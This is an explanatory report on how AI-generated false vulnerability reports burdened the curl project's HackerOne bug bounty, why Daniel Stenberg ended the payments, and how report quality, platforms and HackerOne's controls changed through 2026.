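# Daniel Stenberg on HackerOne, bug bounties and AI-generated vulnerability reports

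## curl's bug bounty and the reports that overwhelmed it

Daniel Stenberg is a Swedish developer who founded curl and still leads it. curl is free, open-source software for moving data to and from servers, available as a command-line tool and as a library, libcurl, that programmers build into their own products. Stenberg works for the software company wolfSSL, according to his speaker biography for the talk *AI slop attacks on the curl project*. The project dates back to November 1996. By February 2026, about 1,400 authors had written its roughly 180,000 lines of code, and the project had one full-time employee, according to Stenberg's slides for *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026).

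He gave that talk at FOSDEM, a conference of open-source developers in Brussels, where he estimated that curl runs in up to 30 billion places. These include phones, vehicles, games consoles and operating systems, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of the talk for the news site LWN. A mistake in curl's code can expose a very large number of people, so the maintainers put security ahead of all their other work. Anyone can therefore interrupt them by sending a vulnerability report, a private message to tell a project that its code has a flaw an attacker could exploit.

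From April 2019 to January 2026, curl also had a bug bounty, which offered money for reports of real vulnerabilities. It ran on HackerOne, a company whose platform receives such reports and handles bounties for other organisations. In 2024 Stenberg began to argue that people hoping for rewards were using language models to produce false reports, and during 2025 he described the project as nearly overwhelmed by them. In October 2026, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that false AI reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that curl's problem was now a very large number of accurate ones.

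### From submission to payment

Stenberg described how curl handled a vulnerability report in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A reporter filled in a form on curl's HackerOne page, and only the reporter and the curl security team could see the submission. The team had seven long-standing maintainers, including Stenberg, and on average one of them replied within an hour.

The team then triaged each report, deciding whether it was real, how serious it was and what to do about it. They dismissed most reports quickly and moved ordinary bugs to the public bug tracker. If a claim seemed plausible, they asked the reporter questions and ran any code the reporter had supplied to trigger the flaw. This could take hours or several days. If the flaw was real, they worked with the reporter to set a severity (low, medium, high or critical) and write a first patch.

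The maintainers put fixes for low- and medium-severity flaws into the public code straight away without mentioning security, so that the fixes got some testing before the next release. They held back fixes for more severe flaws until about 48 hours before the release. For each flaw, they wrote an advisory listing the affected versions and assigned a CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, they warned the people who package curl for open-source operating systems. On release day they published everything, including the original HackerOne report.

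Only then could the reporter ask for money, which came from the Internet Bug Bounty (IBB), a pool that companies fund and HackerOne runs, rather than from curl. HackerOne's rules limited IBB payments to the first person to report a flaw that the project's maintainers had already acknowledged, fixed and disclosed. curl's own bounty rules made its security team the sole judge of whether a flaw counted, with no appeal. The IBB decided the amount and paid the reporter directly. HackerOne hosted curl's program for free.

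So a made-up report could earn money from curl only if it fooled the maintainers into publishing a fix. But a reporter lost very little by submitting one, and the maintainers had to do the work of checking whether it was real.

### What the bounty achieved

When the program opened in April 2019, Stenberg said that curl was competing with other projects for security researchers' time, and that researchers who can earn something are less likely to give up before finding a flaw. The first awards ranged from up to $500 for a low-severity flaw to $2,000 for a critical one. Awards later rose, and in *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024) Stenberg put them at roughly $500 for low, $2,500 for medium and almost $5,000 for high severity. He added that curl itself received 20% of the IBB money for each bounty.

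That October 2024 post has the fullest breakdown of the program. Of 477 reports, the maintainers had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities and 92 as ordinary bugs. Another 311 were neither, and one was still open. The maintainers had rated three of the vulnerabilities high severity and none critical. Rewards had gone to 27 people, including Harry Sintonen, who had earned $29,620 for 25 reports. Stenberg called the bounty "an absolute and undisputed success" at the time.

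Stenberg was still proud of the bug bounty when he closed it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), he gave its final totals as 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards.

The Stack, a technology news site, found a much smaller sum on curl's HackerOne page, which listed $16,300 in payments and 82 resolved reports. A change of payer in 2021 very probably explains the gap. Until then curl had paid rewards out of donations, and in *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (September 2021) Stenberg put the total at almost $17,000. After that, reporters claimed their rewards through the IBB's separate HackerOne page. A GitHub list, *Top reports from curl program at HackerOne*, fits this account. It shows awards for a number of flaws up to mid-2021 and $0 for every later one, even a high-severity flaw from 2023. If this is right, the $16,300 is roughly what curl itself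 paid, and the IBB paid the other $80,000 or more.

### The HTTP/3 report

Stenberg called the false reports AI slop, meaning AI-generated reports that sound convincing but are wrong, misleading or made up. Many people use "slop" for anything made with AI, but he doesn't apply it to accurate reports, even if a model wrote every word. The example he has cited most often arrived on 4 May 2025.

A HackerOne user called evilginx filed report 3125832, *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025), and rated its severity high. HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol that carries web pages, divides a connection into parallel streams. According to evilginx, a malicious server could tell curl that stream 3 depended on stream 7 and that stream 7 depended on stream 3. Evilginx said this loop would corrupt curl's memory and crash it, and might let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

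The submission looked thorough. It had installation steps, code for the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, debugger output and a rule that network defenders could use to detect the attack. To try it, the maintainers had to build the server by applying a patch to aioquic, a Python implementation of HTTP/3, but the patch did not apply to current versions of aioquic. According to Kevin Purdy's Ars Technica article *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, the maintainers asked for a new patch file and never got one. The reporter instead answered questions nobody had asked, such as "What is a Cyclic Dependency?", and gave basic instructions for applying a patch with git, a tool for tracking changes to code.

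The crash supposedly happened in a function named `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. evilginx included a debugger session that stopped inside it, with one of the processor's registers full of the byte 41, which stands for the letter A. The malicious server sent long runs of that letter, so a programmer would expect to see this if the server's data had overwritten curl's memory. Stenberg's reply began "There is no function named like this", as quoted in The New Stack's *Curl Fights a Flood of AI-Generated Bug Reports From HackerOne* (2025). A debugger cannot stop in a function that does not exist, so the session was fake too, including the crash and the register contents. Stenberg later put these points on a slide headed "LIES". According to Brockmeier, he told the FOSDEM audience that he had been inexperienced with such reports and had "wasted far too much time" on this one.

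evilginx was not new to HackerOne. According to The New Stack, the software engineer Randy Clinton pointed out that the same account seemed to have earned over $1,900 from other organisations there, Adobe and Starbucks among them. Harry Sintonen, the researcher who had earned the most from curl's bounty, concluded that some organisations pay for slop because paying costs them less than hiring an expert to check. That may be so, but the payments don't establish it, since the earlier reports could have been sound.

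### Why a convincing report takes longer to dismiss

curl's bug bounty had always attracted false reports. In his January 2024 post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described "luck seekers" who searched the source code for suspicious-looking patterns, or ran a simple scanner, and submitted the results without checking them. Roughly two thirds of the 415 reports up to then had been neither a vulnerability nor a bug, but these had caused little trouble because the maintainers could reject them as quickly as the most obvious spam. Many luck seekers, for instance, complained that curl's website exposed information. A maintainer could dismiss these reports at a glance, since the bounty did not cover the website and its contents were public anyway.

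Language models remove the signs that let a maintainer reject a bad report at a glance. Stenberg's example was a report of 28 December 2023 about a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for data) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English and proposed a fix, and the reporter had a decent record on HackerOne. Nineteen minutes after his first reply, Stenberg had read the code three times without finding the overflow. He asked where it was, got an answer that made no sense, and asked again. He closed the report that afternoon. A few months earlier, he had needed far less time for a report whose sender openly credited Bard, Google's chatbot at the time.

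Such reports are hard to refute because a maintainer has to show that something is absent. A patch that fails to apply may be fake, or the maintainer may have the wrong version of the software. A function missing from curl may belong to one of the libraries curl uses, or to an older release. Sintonen noted that such reporters, when challenged, point to other versions of the components and cite code changes that never happened. He wrote that an expert will spot the contradictions, but only after spending time on them, and that few people have the expertise.

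The team also could not reject a report just because it read as if a chatbot had written it. Stenberg accepted that people with weak English use AI to translate or polish genuine findings. The style was a reason for suspicion, but he still had to judge the claim itself. Because security came first, time spent refuting a false claim delayed the repair of real bugs.

### The question and the bans

Two days after the HTTP/3 report, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, reproduced a LinkedIn post in which Stenberg announced new rules for reporting flaws in curl through HackerOne. Everyone submitting a report now had to answer "Did you use an AI to find the problem or generate this submission?" Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood their own report. Curl would also instantly ban anyone whose report the team judged to be slop. "We are effectively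 being DDoSed", Stenberg wrote, comparing the reports to an attack in which many computers overload a server with requests. He added that, as of May 2025, curl had not received a single valid security report made with AI help, though it later did.

On 15 May he followed up with guidelines for contributors, which The New Stack summarised. Reporters who used AI had to disclose it, confirm for themselves that the flaw existed, and write the report in their own words.

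Neither measure helped much. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that reporters admitted to using AI in three or four submissions and then stopped admitting it. A banned reporter could open a new account the next day. By spring 2025, six years into the program, he had counted 11 cases of AI slop among 520 reports. His public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, had 36 entries by late November, with the HTTP/3 report at number 15.

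The list has only 36 reports, but it leaves out those that Stenberg found highly suspicious but did not class as slop. He estimated the true share of slop at about 20% of submissions in July 2025 and at 30% to 70% in the FOSDEM slides, where he conceded that the rate was hard to assess. The fall in the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities is firmer evidence that something had gone wrong, and Stenberg cited it when he ended the payments.

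### Chronology

- January 2024: Stenberg publishes *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*.
- May 2025: After the HTTP/3 report, curl makes the question about AI use mandatory and starts banning senders of slop on the spot.
- July 2025: In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg says curl may have to drop its cash rewards.
- 31 January 2026: The bounty ends, and curl moves its vulnerability reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, the site that hosts its code.
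- 1 March 2026: curl returns to HackerOne, still without rewards, as Stenberg announced in *curl security moves again* (2026).
- July 2026: curl accepts no vulnerability reports for a month, which Stenberg's announcement called the "curl summer of bliss".
- 26 October 2026: Under the policy in Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), reports of low and medium severity go to public GitHub issues, and only the more serious ones stay private on HackerOne.

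## Do cash rewards cause the flood?

Stenberg's case against paying for vulnerability reports is an argument about incentives. He made it piecemeal in blog posts, emails and talks, but it comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Money attracts people who hope to get lucky.
2. Language models let them write a plausible report at almost no cost.
3. A wrong report costs its sender almost nothing.
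4. So it pays to send many reports, even if hardly any succeed.

At FOSDEM, Stenberg described curl's top award, up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, as the "pipe dream" that led people to label every report critical, according to Brockmeier. Senders needed little more than a chatbot to write a report. The New Stack reported that one sender left the prompt in the submission, which ended with "and make it sound alarming".

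HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes their report as not applicable. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that this penalty for wrong reports was a mild threat to experienced users and a pointless one to newcomers, who could open a new account as easily as banned users did.

The bounty paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each. If we assume, for illustration, that a report has a 1% chance of being right, it is worth about $11.50 to its sender. That is a terrible return on two days of careful work, but someone who spends five minutes on each report with a chatbot would average about $138 an hour. A lucky guess would more probably turn up a low-severity flaw worth about $500, which would make each report worth $5. Even senders who misjudge the odds have a reason to submit if they believe the next report might pay.

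Senders can also try other organisations. The sender of the fake HTTP/3 report had reportedly earned over $1,900 elsewhere, though perhaps for sound reports. Harry Sintonen thought this sender had miscalculated with curl, whose maintainers can check a claim far better than the average organisation. But if other programs pay for slop, curl cannot remove the temptation just by being strict, since a sender who tries dozens of programs needs only one that pays without checking.

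### The numbers behind the decision

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of submissions confirmed as real vulnerabilities had dropped from somewhat more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% from the start of 2025.

Stenberg gave three reasons for ending the bounty: AI slop, worse reports than ever from humans, and many reporters who seemed to want to find fault with curl rather than help improve it. These reporters would argue at length that a finding was critical but not write a fix. In curl's documentation, the maintainers blamed the money more directly. They wrote that the prospect of a reward created "too strong incentives" to hunt for problems and invent them dishonestly (quoted in Neowin's *Beloved tool, cURL is shutting down its bug bounty over AI slop*).

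The share of reports that are confirmed can fall because people find fewer real flaws or because they send more wrong reports. Stenberg thought that researchers might have found the easy flaws in the program's first five years, but his totals suggest that this explains only a small part of the fall. curl had confirmed 73 vulnerabilities by October 2024, five and a half years into the program, or about 13 a year. Stenberg counted 78 in April 2025, and the total reached 87 by late January 2026, a pace of about 12 a year. Meanwhile, curl received many more reports that described no vulnerability.

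### Did the senders want money?

Some of the people who sent those extra reports may not have been gambling on a reward. In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that many of them seemed to believe they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them. He listed this alongside money as a cause in his FOSDEM slides. In December 2025, a commenter on the social network Mastodon pointed out that the number of reports to curl had risen steeply that year even without the 35 or so that Stenberg had marked as likely slop. Stenberg replied that he suspected many people had been fooled by an AI and had then written up the report in a human way, which hid the AI's role, but he called this "just one theory".

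A sincere sender may still have started looking for bugs because of the reward, but sincerity makes ending the reward less certain to stop the reports. Without a reward, someone who knows the odds are poor will stop, but someone who believes they have found a critical flaw in software on billions of devices still has a good reason to report it. Stenberg recognized this in July 2025, when he warned that taking the money away might not stop the flood.

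HackerOne supplied a comparison for the January 2026 announcement that fits the incentive argument less well. Over the previous four quarters, the number of reports to curl had risen sharply. Reports to other open-source programs that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly, though Node.js also had a surge. People reporting to those programs had the same chatbots, so something particular to curl must also have mattered.

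Stenberg still suspected that money was "a big part of the explanation", but he left open why curl suffered more than others. One possible reason is that curl is written in C, which makes it easy to mishandle memory. On Stenberg's July 2025 list of slop, 11 of the 21 titles refer to alleged overflows, leaks or similar mistakes, and a chatbot can invent such a flaw for almost any C function. This is a guess, though, and it fits Rails better than Ruby or Node, which also contain a lot of C and C++.

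There is also evidence of floods at projects that pay no bounty. Brockmeier reports that after Stenberg's FOSDEM talk, an audience member said their project had never offered one but had still seen reports rise by 600%. That is one anecdote about an unnamed project. The Linux kernel's security list, which does not pay for reports, is a better-documented case. The developer Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said that the list had gone from two or three reports a week to about ten, and that AI slop was the only difference.

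Stenberg had doubts of his own. In August 2025 he sent curl's mailing list a plan with three steps, each to follow only if the one before had not helped enough, as Stenberg (2025), in *A future off HackerOne?*, set out:

1. Leave HackerOne for GitHub, in the hope that bans would work better there, and stay in the Internet Bug Bounty if it allowed this.
2. Drop the rewards, at least temporarily.
3. Add some "friction", such as a contract or a deposit before curl accepts a report.

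Stenberg suspected that dropping the rewards "won't change things much." But a month earlier, he had written in a mailing-list reply, *rethink the bug-bounty?* (Stenberg, 2025), that the bounty had possibly served its purpose and that curl should perhaps abandon it to remove the incentive for "sloppers".

The curl project left HackerOne and stopped the payments on the same day. Under the August plan, the maintainers could have seen the effect of changing platforms before they changed the payments. Doing both at once made it much harder to tell which change had worked.

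### Paying for flaws or charging for reports

Stenberg had good reason to hesitate before ending the bounty. In May 2025, when a security tester suggested giving up on bounties and hiring full-time staff, Stenberg answered that curl's bounty had paid $86,000 for 78 confirmed vulnerabilities, and that "No professional would come even close to that cost/performance ratio", as The New Stack reported. That is about $1,100 per flaw, and the program paid nothing for reports that turned out to be wrong. But the figure leaves out the maintainers' time, more of which was taken up as false reports multiplied. Stenberg expected to lose some skilled professionals if the bounty ended, but by January 2026 he believed that the best reporters would still come forward.

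The main alternative to ending the bounty was to charge people for submitting. In May 2025, Tobias Heldt, co-founder of the security company XOR, proposed that researchers put down a small deposit and get it back if their report met a basic standard. In the illustration above, a $12 deposit would remove the profit for a sender with a 1% chance of a reward, who would expect to win $11.50 and lose $11.88. The deposit would hardly matter to a researcher with an even chance, who would expect to win $575 and lose $6.

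Stenberg first said that charging a refundable fee for reports "could be a workable model" and suggested that companies like HackerOne take the lead. By July he thought that a fee would slow the reports down but was "rather hostile" for a project that wants to be open to everyone. Neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for collecting it. In January 2026 he gave more reasons against charging even a small amount: taking payments from many countries is complicated, refunds and complaints would make more work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He did not rule out a fee in the future.

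His worry about shutting people out is stronger now that curl pays nothing. When curl paid bounties, a good researcher could expect to earn far more than the deposit, but now anyone who paid a deposit would be risking money just to help.

### What happened after the payments stopped

The early signs were mixed. On 4 February 2026, three days after the change took effect, Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Eight days later the number of reports had fallen, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought the drop might be a temporary effect of the move to GitHub. Some slop had already turned up there too.

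By the end of the month, reports had dropped sharply. curl had received only eight during its time on GitHub, one of them a real vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. In one week of December, while the bounty was still running, it had received six, two of them clearly slop, as Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* noted. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg wondered whether the "sloptimists" only needed time to find the new address, and whether going back to HackerOne would let them in again.

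New reports arrived as soon as HackerOne reopened, as if people had been waiting for it, but few of them were slop. In mid-March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, wrote that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward since the reopening. A week later, curl again received six reports in a week, but obvious slop was still rarer than before the payments ended, according to *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*.

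On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. The table compares his figures from that post with his April 2025 totals, his July 2025 estimates and the 2026 averages in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a November 2026 post.

| Period | Reports | AI slop | Confirmed rate | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2025 | 520 in total | 2% | 15% | 20% |
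| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 20% | About 5% | No figure |
| Spring 2026, without rewards | About double the 2025 rate | "Not a problem" | 15–16% | Much higher than before |
| 2026 up to November | No figure | Practically none since spring | Above 11% | About 43% |

The slop figures are the least reliable, since they depend on what Stenberg recognised and chose to mark. Before the flood, about a third of reports described a real problem, either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug, compared with more than half in 2026. The confirmed rates are not strictly comparable over time, because curl has gradually raised its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability.

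The slop rate was still low in October 2026, when Stenberg gave a talk for the Swedish internet company Netnod, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). One of his slides read "The slop rate stays low" and another read "High quality in large volumes".

People also kept finding real vulnerabilities in curl after the bounty ended. By November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year, compared with 87 in almost seven years of rewards. The 81 include any confirmed in January, when curl still paid, but most people evidently did not need the money to look for flaws in curl. At the bounty's old average of $1,150, those 81 flaws would have cost about $93,000, nearly as much as the whole program had paid out, though many were minor and would have earned less.

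### Money, platform or better models

The move to GitHub probably explains much of the drop in reports in February. Reports picked up immediately when curl returned to HackerOne, although curl still paid no rewards. But the platform cannot explain why slop stayed rare after March, because curl was back on HackerOne, where the slop used to arrive.

Better AI tools explain more of the improvement in reports than the end of payments does. When a Mastodon user asked what curl had changed to get better reports, Stenberg answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Curl had in fact just stopped paying and switched platforms twice, but the tools had started to improve well before the payments ended. On 11 August 2025, the day before Stenberg posted his three-step plan, Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. Stenberg later wrote that it was the first accurate report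 curl had received that seemed to have used AI. By mid-December, people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities that curl was waiting to publish.

Other projects saw the same change. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list, which had no bounty, rose again in early 2026 to between five and ten a day, and Tarreau said most were now correct. When Stenberg asked on Mastodon that April, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Git, told him they were seeing the trend too. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were probably more likely to answer. Still, curl's decision to stop paying cannot have improved the reports that other projects received.

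Better tools did not get rid of slop everywhere, though. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI and T-Mobile, saw submissions more than quadruple over three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false positives or poor AI-generated findings. That same month, curl offered no money and received little obvious slop. Bugcrowd handles many companies with different products, so it is not a close match for a single C project. But the people reporting to Bugcrowd, which paid for bugs, had access to the same models as the people reporting to curl, and they still sent mostly junk.

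The evidence is against cash as the cause of the flood as a whole, since curl received about twice as many reports without paying rewards. Cash may well have drawn some of the slop. Curl could test this most clearly by paying again and seeing whether the slop came back, but its current disclosure policy rules out rewards.

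## What Stenberg asked of HackerOne and what it did

Curl could stop paying for reports without HackerOne's help, but only HackerOne could change who could submit them through its platform. Stenberg asked the company for help several times in 2025, at first without knowing exactly what he wanted.

In May, soon after the HTTP/3 report, Stenberg called on HackerOne to do "something, something stronger, to act on this", according to The New Stack, and offered to help build the tools. In July, he asked for more "tools and knobs to tweak" and hinted that curl might otherwise leave. He admitted he did not know exactly how HackerOne should change.

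By August, Patrick Monnerat had suggested on curl's mailing list that the project consider reports only from people with a positive reputation score. Stenberg thought this was worth trying, but he wanted HackerOne to turn everyone else away before they could submit. Accepting a report and then closing it at once because of the sender's score struck him as "icky" and even disrespectful. "But HackerOne has no such setting", he wrote, and he complained that the company did not seem very willing to work with curl on the problem. When Monnerat asked about other platforms, Stenberg suspected that curl would have to add a threshold to GitHub or build something itself. He was not keen to try "22 different alternatives".

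### The threshold HackerOne did have

HackerOne lets programs set a minimum score for reporters, based on Signal rather than reputation. Reporters gain or lose reputation points depending on how a program judges their reports, and Signal is the average number of points per report. Someone who gains 7 points for one report and loses 5 for another has a Signal of 1.0. A reporter can therefore build up a large reputation by sending many mediocre reports without earning a high Signal.

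When HackerOne introduced the threshold, 28% of the reports on its platform were spam or not applicable, and 10% of reporters had sent half of these, according to HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements*. The announcement is undated, but HackerOne now describes a threshold of 0.0 as "the long-standing default" for most programs, so the setting very probably existed when Stenberg said it did not.

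Under the current rules, in HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, the threshold works as follows:

1. The program chooses a minimum Signal between −1.0 and 7.0, or turns the requirement off.
2. HackerOne works out each reporter's Signal from the last 365 days. Anyone who meets the minimum can submit freely.
3. Anyone below it has to use a trial report. Each person has three, which they share out among all the programs whose minimum they miss.
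4. If any program accepts one of their reports as real, they go back to three. They get one back if a trial report turns out to duplicate a real report that was not yet public.
5. Someone who uses up all three without a success has to wait 90 days for more.

An older version of HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, also undated, offered only three thresholds (−1.0, 0.0 and 1.0) and allowed people below them five reports every 30 days. Someone whose reports were always wrong could have sent 60 a year under those rules, compared with about 12 now.

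Stenberg was wrong if he meant that HackerOne had no threshold, but right that it could not do what he wanted. The threshold limited how many reports people with poor records could send, but did not block them entirely. Someone who sent curl a single false report might never reach the limit, and a banned user could get more trial reports by opening a new account. The threshold might not have applied to the senders of the HTTP/3 and WebSocket reports, who both seemed to have decent records.

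No public record shows whether curl had set a threshold. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg wrote that the reputation system and "available program settings" had not been enough, but did not name the settings. Curl may have had the default threshold without anyone choosing it.

Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser, went further. Its security team received over 30 reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026, more than it could handle. It therefore set a Signal threshold of 1.0, announced in Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Newcomers, who had no Signal yet, could still report through HackerOne until 19 February, when the team began asking them to contact a maintainer on the chat service Slack instead.

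This was the kind of barrier to newcomers that Stenberg had wanted in August. Node.js did not explain how it set this up, and according to HackerOne's current documentation, a higher threshold shuts nobody out completely. Such a barrier could also make curl miss real findings. Most reports to a project like curl come from people it has never heard from before, according to *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Some of these people will have a record with other programs, though.

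GitHub, which runs its own bounty on HackerOne, chose a milder version in July 2026. It added a Signal threshold to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports but said newcomers would still get up to four submissions (GitHub, 2026).

### HackerOne's replies

Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder and chief technology officer, responded to the complaints on 16 May 2025, telling The New Stack that reporters could use AI as long as their reports were clear, accurate and actionable. He said HackerOne would treat reports of hallucinated vulnerabilities as spam and take action against the people who sent them.

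Stenberg's standard was much the same as HackerOne's, but they disagreed about when the platform should step in. HackerOne could punish a hallucinated report only after someone had identified it as one, and at curl the maintainers had to do that.

Rice also said that the quality of reports was rising overall because AI helped people write clearly, and that HackerOne had not found widespread evidence of hallucinations. This could be true of the platform as a whole but not of curl, where clear writing was part of the problem. HackerOne's own comparison later showed that curl was getting more noise than similar open-source programs.

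On 22 July 2025, eight days after Stenberg asked for tools and knobs, HackerOne (2025) announced Hai Triage. Its AI agents pick out reports that are duplicates or outside a program's scope, and human analysts check the rest. The HTTP/3 report was neither a duplicate nor out of scope, so the agents would presumably have passed it to an analyst, who might have caught it before it reached curl. But only the reporter and the curl security team could see a new submission to curl, which suggests that HackerOne's analysts were not checking curl's reports.

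Seth Larson, the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation, had already objected to the general idea of using AI to filter AI output. In *Don't bring slop to a slop fight*, published that March, Larson (2025) argued that it does not address the real issue, which he called subsidization. The New Stack quoted him as saying that such filtering only leads to more use of generative AI, and that he did not want to send that signal to the investors who fund it.

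Larson objects to what such a filter encourages, which leaves open whether the filter works. Jim Clover, an IT director, said he had run the slop report through ChatGPT, which correctly flagged that the report cited nonexistent functions. That is only one test, on a report Stenberg had already exposed. Still, a maintainer who could avoid hours of checking would have a good reason to accept the drawback that worried Larson.

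After curl left the platform, Michiel Prins, another HackerOne co-founder, told The Stack that programs had ways to reduce AI-generated reports without ending their bounties. He conceded that these might be harder for open-source projects to use, because of their open principles and limited resources. HackerOne later advised programs to refine their scope and submission guidelines and to combine AI triage with human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. A narrower scope would not have helped curl much, because many of the false reports described memory errors in its main code, which no serious security program could exclude.

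### To GitHub and back

In July 2025, Stenberg wrote that there would be no point in staying on HackerOne without a bounty. He preferred GitHub to a mailing list because it had some useful features, people dislike email, and filtering spam from the list was already a nuisance. He also hoped that bans would work better on GitHub, since people tend to keep their accounts there longer. When he announced the move to GitHub in January 2026, he added that changing platforms would make the end of the rewards more visible.

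Stenberg left HackerOne on good terms. He wrote that "Hackerone was good to us", thanked the company for its free hosting, and thanked the Internet Bug Bounty (IBB) for paying the rewards.

When curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, Stenberg called the move to GitHub a mistake. The team had assumed that a system many open-source projects used would be good enough for curl. He published twelve requirements for a reporting system and a list of fifteen problems with GitHub's. The table groups the requirements by purpose and lists the main problems with GitHub's system.

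| Purpose | What Stenberg wanted | Where GitHub fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving reports | Reports of security problems, from people with an account, that start out visible only to the reporter and the security team | GitHub sent the whole report by email, which is not secure, and curl could not turn this off |
| Discussing them | Discussion with the reporter and invited guests, plus messages that only the team can see | No team-only messages |
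| Publishing the outcome | Disclosure of every report, right or wrong, marked as valid or invalid, with tags such as "AI slop" | No way to publish invalid reports, and no tags |
| Writing advisories | Help with producing the advisory, and a CVE field that accepts curl's own numbers | curl could not edit the CVE field |
| Limiting abuse | Bans, and preferably extra conditions such as a rate limit or a minimum account age | No direct way to block a user from within a report |

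GitHub clearly failed five of the twelve: team-only messages, disclosure of every report, marking reports as valid or invalid, tags, and curl's own CVE numbers. It partly failed on privacy and bans. Some of the other problems, such as the lack of a quote button, were only irritating.

Only the last row of the table is about keeping bad reports out. Curl went back to HackerOne because it was better for managing reports once they had arrived, and Stenberg mentioned no new filter in his announcement. Disclosure mattered particularly to him. He wanted the public to see incorrect reports as well as correct ones, and he had built his list of AI slop from the incorrect ones.

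Email had some of the same drawbacks. The team would have struggled to keep track of several open cases or to publish the invalid ones. Stenberg also expected that curl would increasingly need to know how reporters had behaved towards other projects, which a mailing list cannot show. HackerOne's scores show this to some extent, though he had found them too weak in 2025. A commenter suggested using GitLab, a rival to GitHub, because its confidential issues have labels and private notes. But the commenter admitted that every member of a project can read these issues, which would probably rule them out for most projects.

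### The pause in IBB rewards

HackerOne stopped accepting new submissions to the Internet Bug Bounty (IBB) on 27 March 2026, although it continued to process and pay for those it already had. The IBB had given projects a share of each reward because it was meant to support fixing flaws as well as finding them. HackerOne said AI-assisted research had shifted the balance between the number of findings and the capacity of open-source projects to fix them. It wanted to reconsider the incentives before taking more submissions.

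HackerOne was worried that projects could not keep up with the flaws people were finding. Stenberg had ended curl's rewards two months earlier for almost the opposite reason, which was that too few reports described real flaws.

If curl had kept its bounty, the pause would have forced it to find another source of money for new rewards within about eight weeks. Node.js, which had been part of the IBB since 2016, explained that it had to pause its bounty too because it had no budget of its own for rewards.

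### When the AI reports began

HackerOne dates the surge in AI reports much later than Stenberg does. In *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026), Tony Lee, the company's vice president of operations, wrote that new AI models and tools more than doubled the number of reports across the industry from February 2026. Lee published the post in May and, in a November update, called January 2026 the "human-only submission era".

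That label is wrong, because Stenberg had been complaining about AI-generated reports since January 2024. HackerOne also knew about the problem by May 2025, when Rice called hallucinated reports "frustratingly difficult to validate" and said the company was working on them. The surge at Node.js also came before February, although its security team complained of low-quality reports and did not mention AI.

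Lee's date fits the total number of reports better. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source programs that had bounties and found that they had mostly seen no increase up to January 2026. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) thought that curl's flood of high-quality reports had started around March. So it seems that false reports hit curl especially hard in 2025, and that both good and bad reports then rose much more widely in 2026. Most of HackerOne's new controls came after the 2026 rise.

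The rise continued through the year. In the third quarter, HackerOne received a record number of reports, 130% more than a year earlier and 22% more than in the second quarter. By October, it was triaging about 2.4 times as many reports as a year before, so its capacity had grown roughly in line with the volume. That month, it validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours.

### Which measures reach an unpaid program

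In February 2026, HackerOne released AI tools for people who run security programs, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). HackerOne then updated its code of conduct to clarify that reporters are responsible for what they submit, even if a tool wrote the first draft. The rule also applies to people who report to curl, but it still depends on someone checking the report first.

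Between July and September, HackerOne began requiring people to verify their identity before submitting to a bounty program. Of HackerOne's measures, this one best addresses Stenberg's complaint about new accounts, because it should make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. But it does not cover programs that pay nothing, like curl's, which are still open to everyone.

The limit on trial reports may not help curl either. According to a HackerOne help page, people who have used up their trial reports can still submit to vulnerability disclosure programs, HackerOne's term for programs that take reports without offering rewards. HackerOne originally introduced the threshold for both paid and unpaid programs, so it is unclear how much it still protects unpaid ones.

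Programs that can use the limit can also lower the number of trial reports one person may have open with them from three to two or one, but they have to ask their contact at HackerOne to do it. Open-source projects can get the company's Enterprise software for free, but without the dedicated support that paying customers receive, according to HackerOne's *Community Edition*. A project on the free plan may therefore have no contact to ask.

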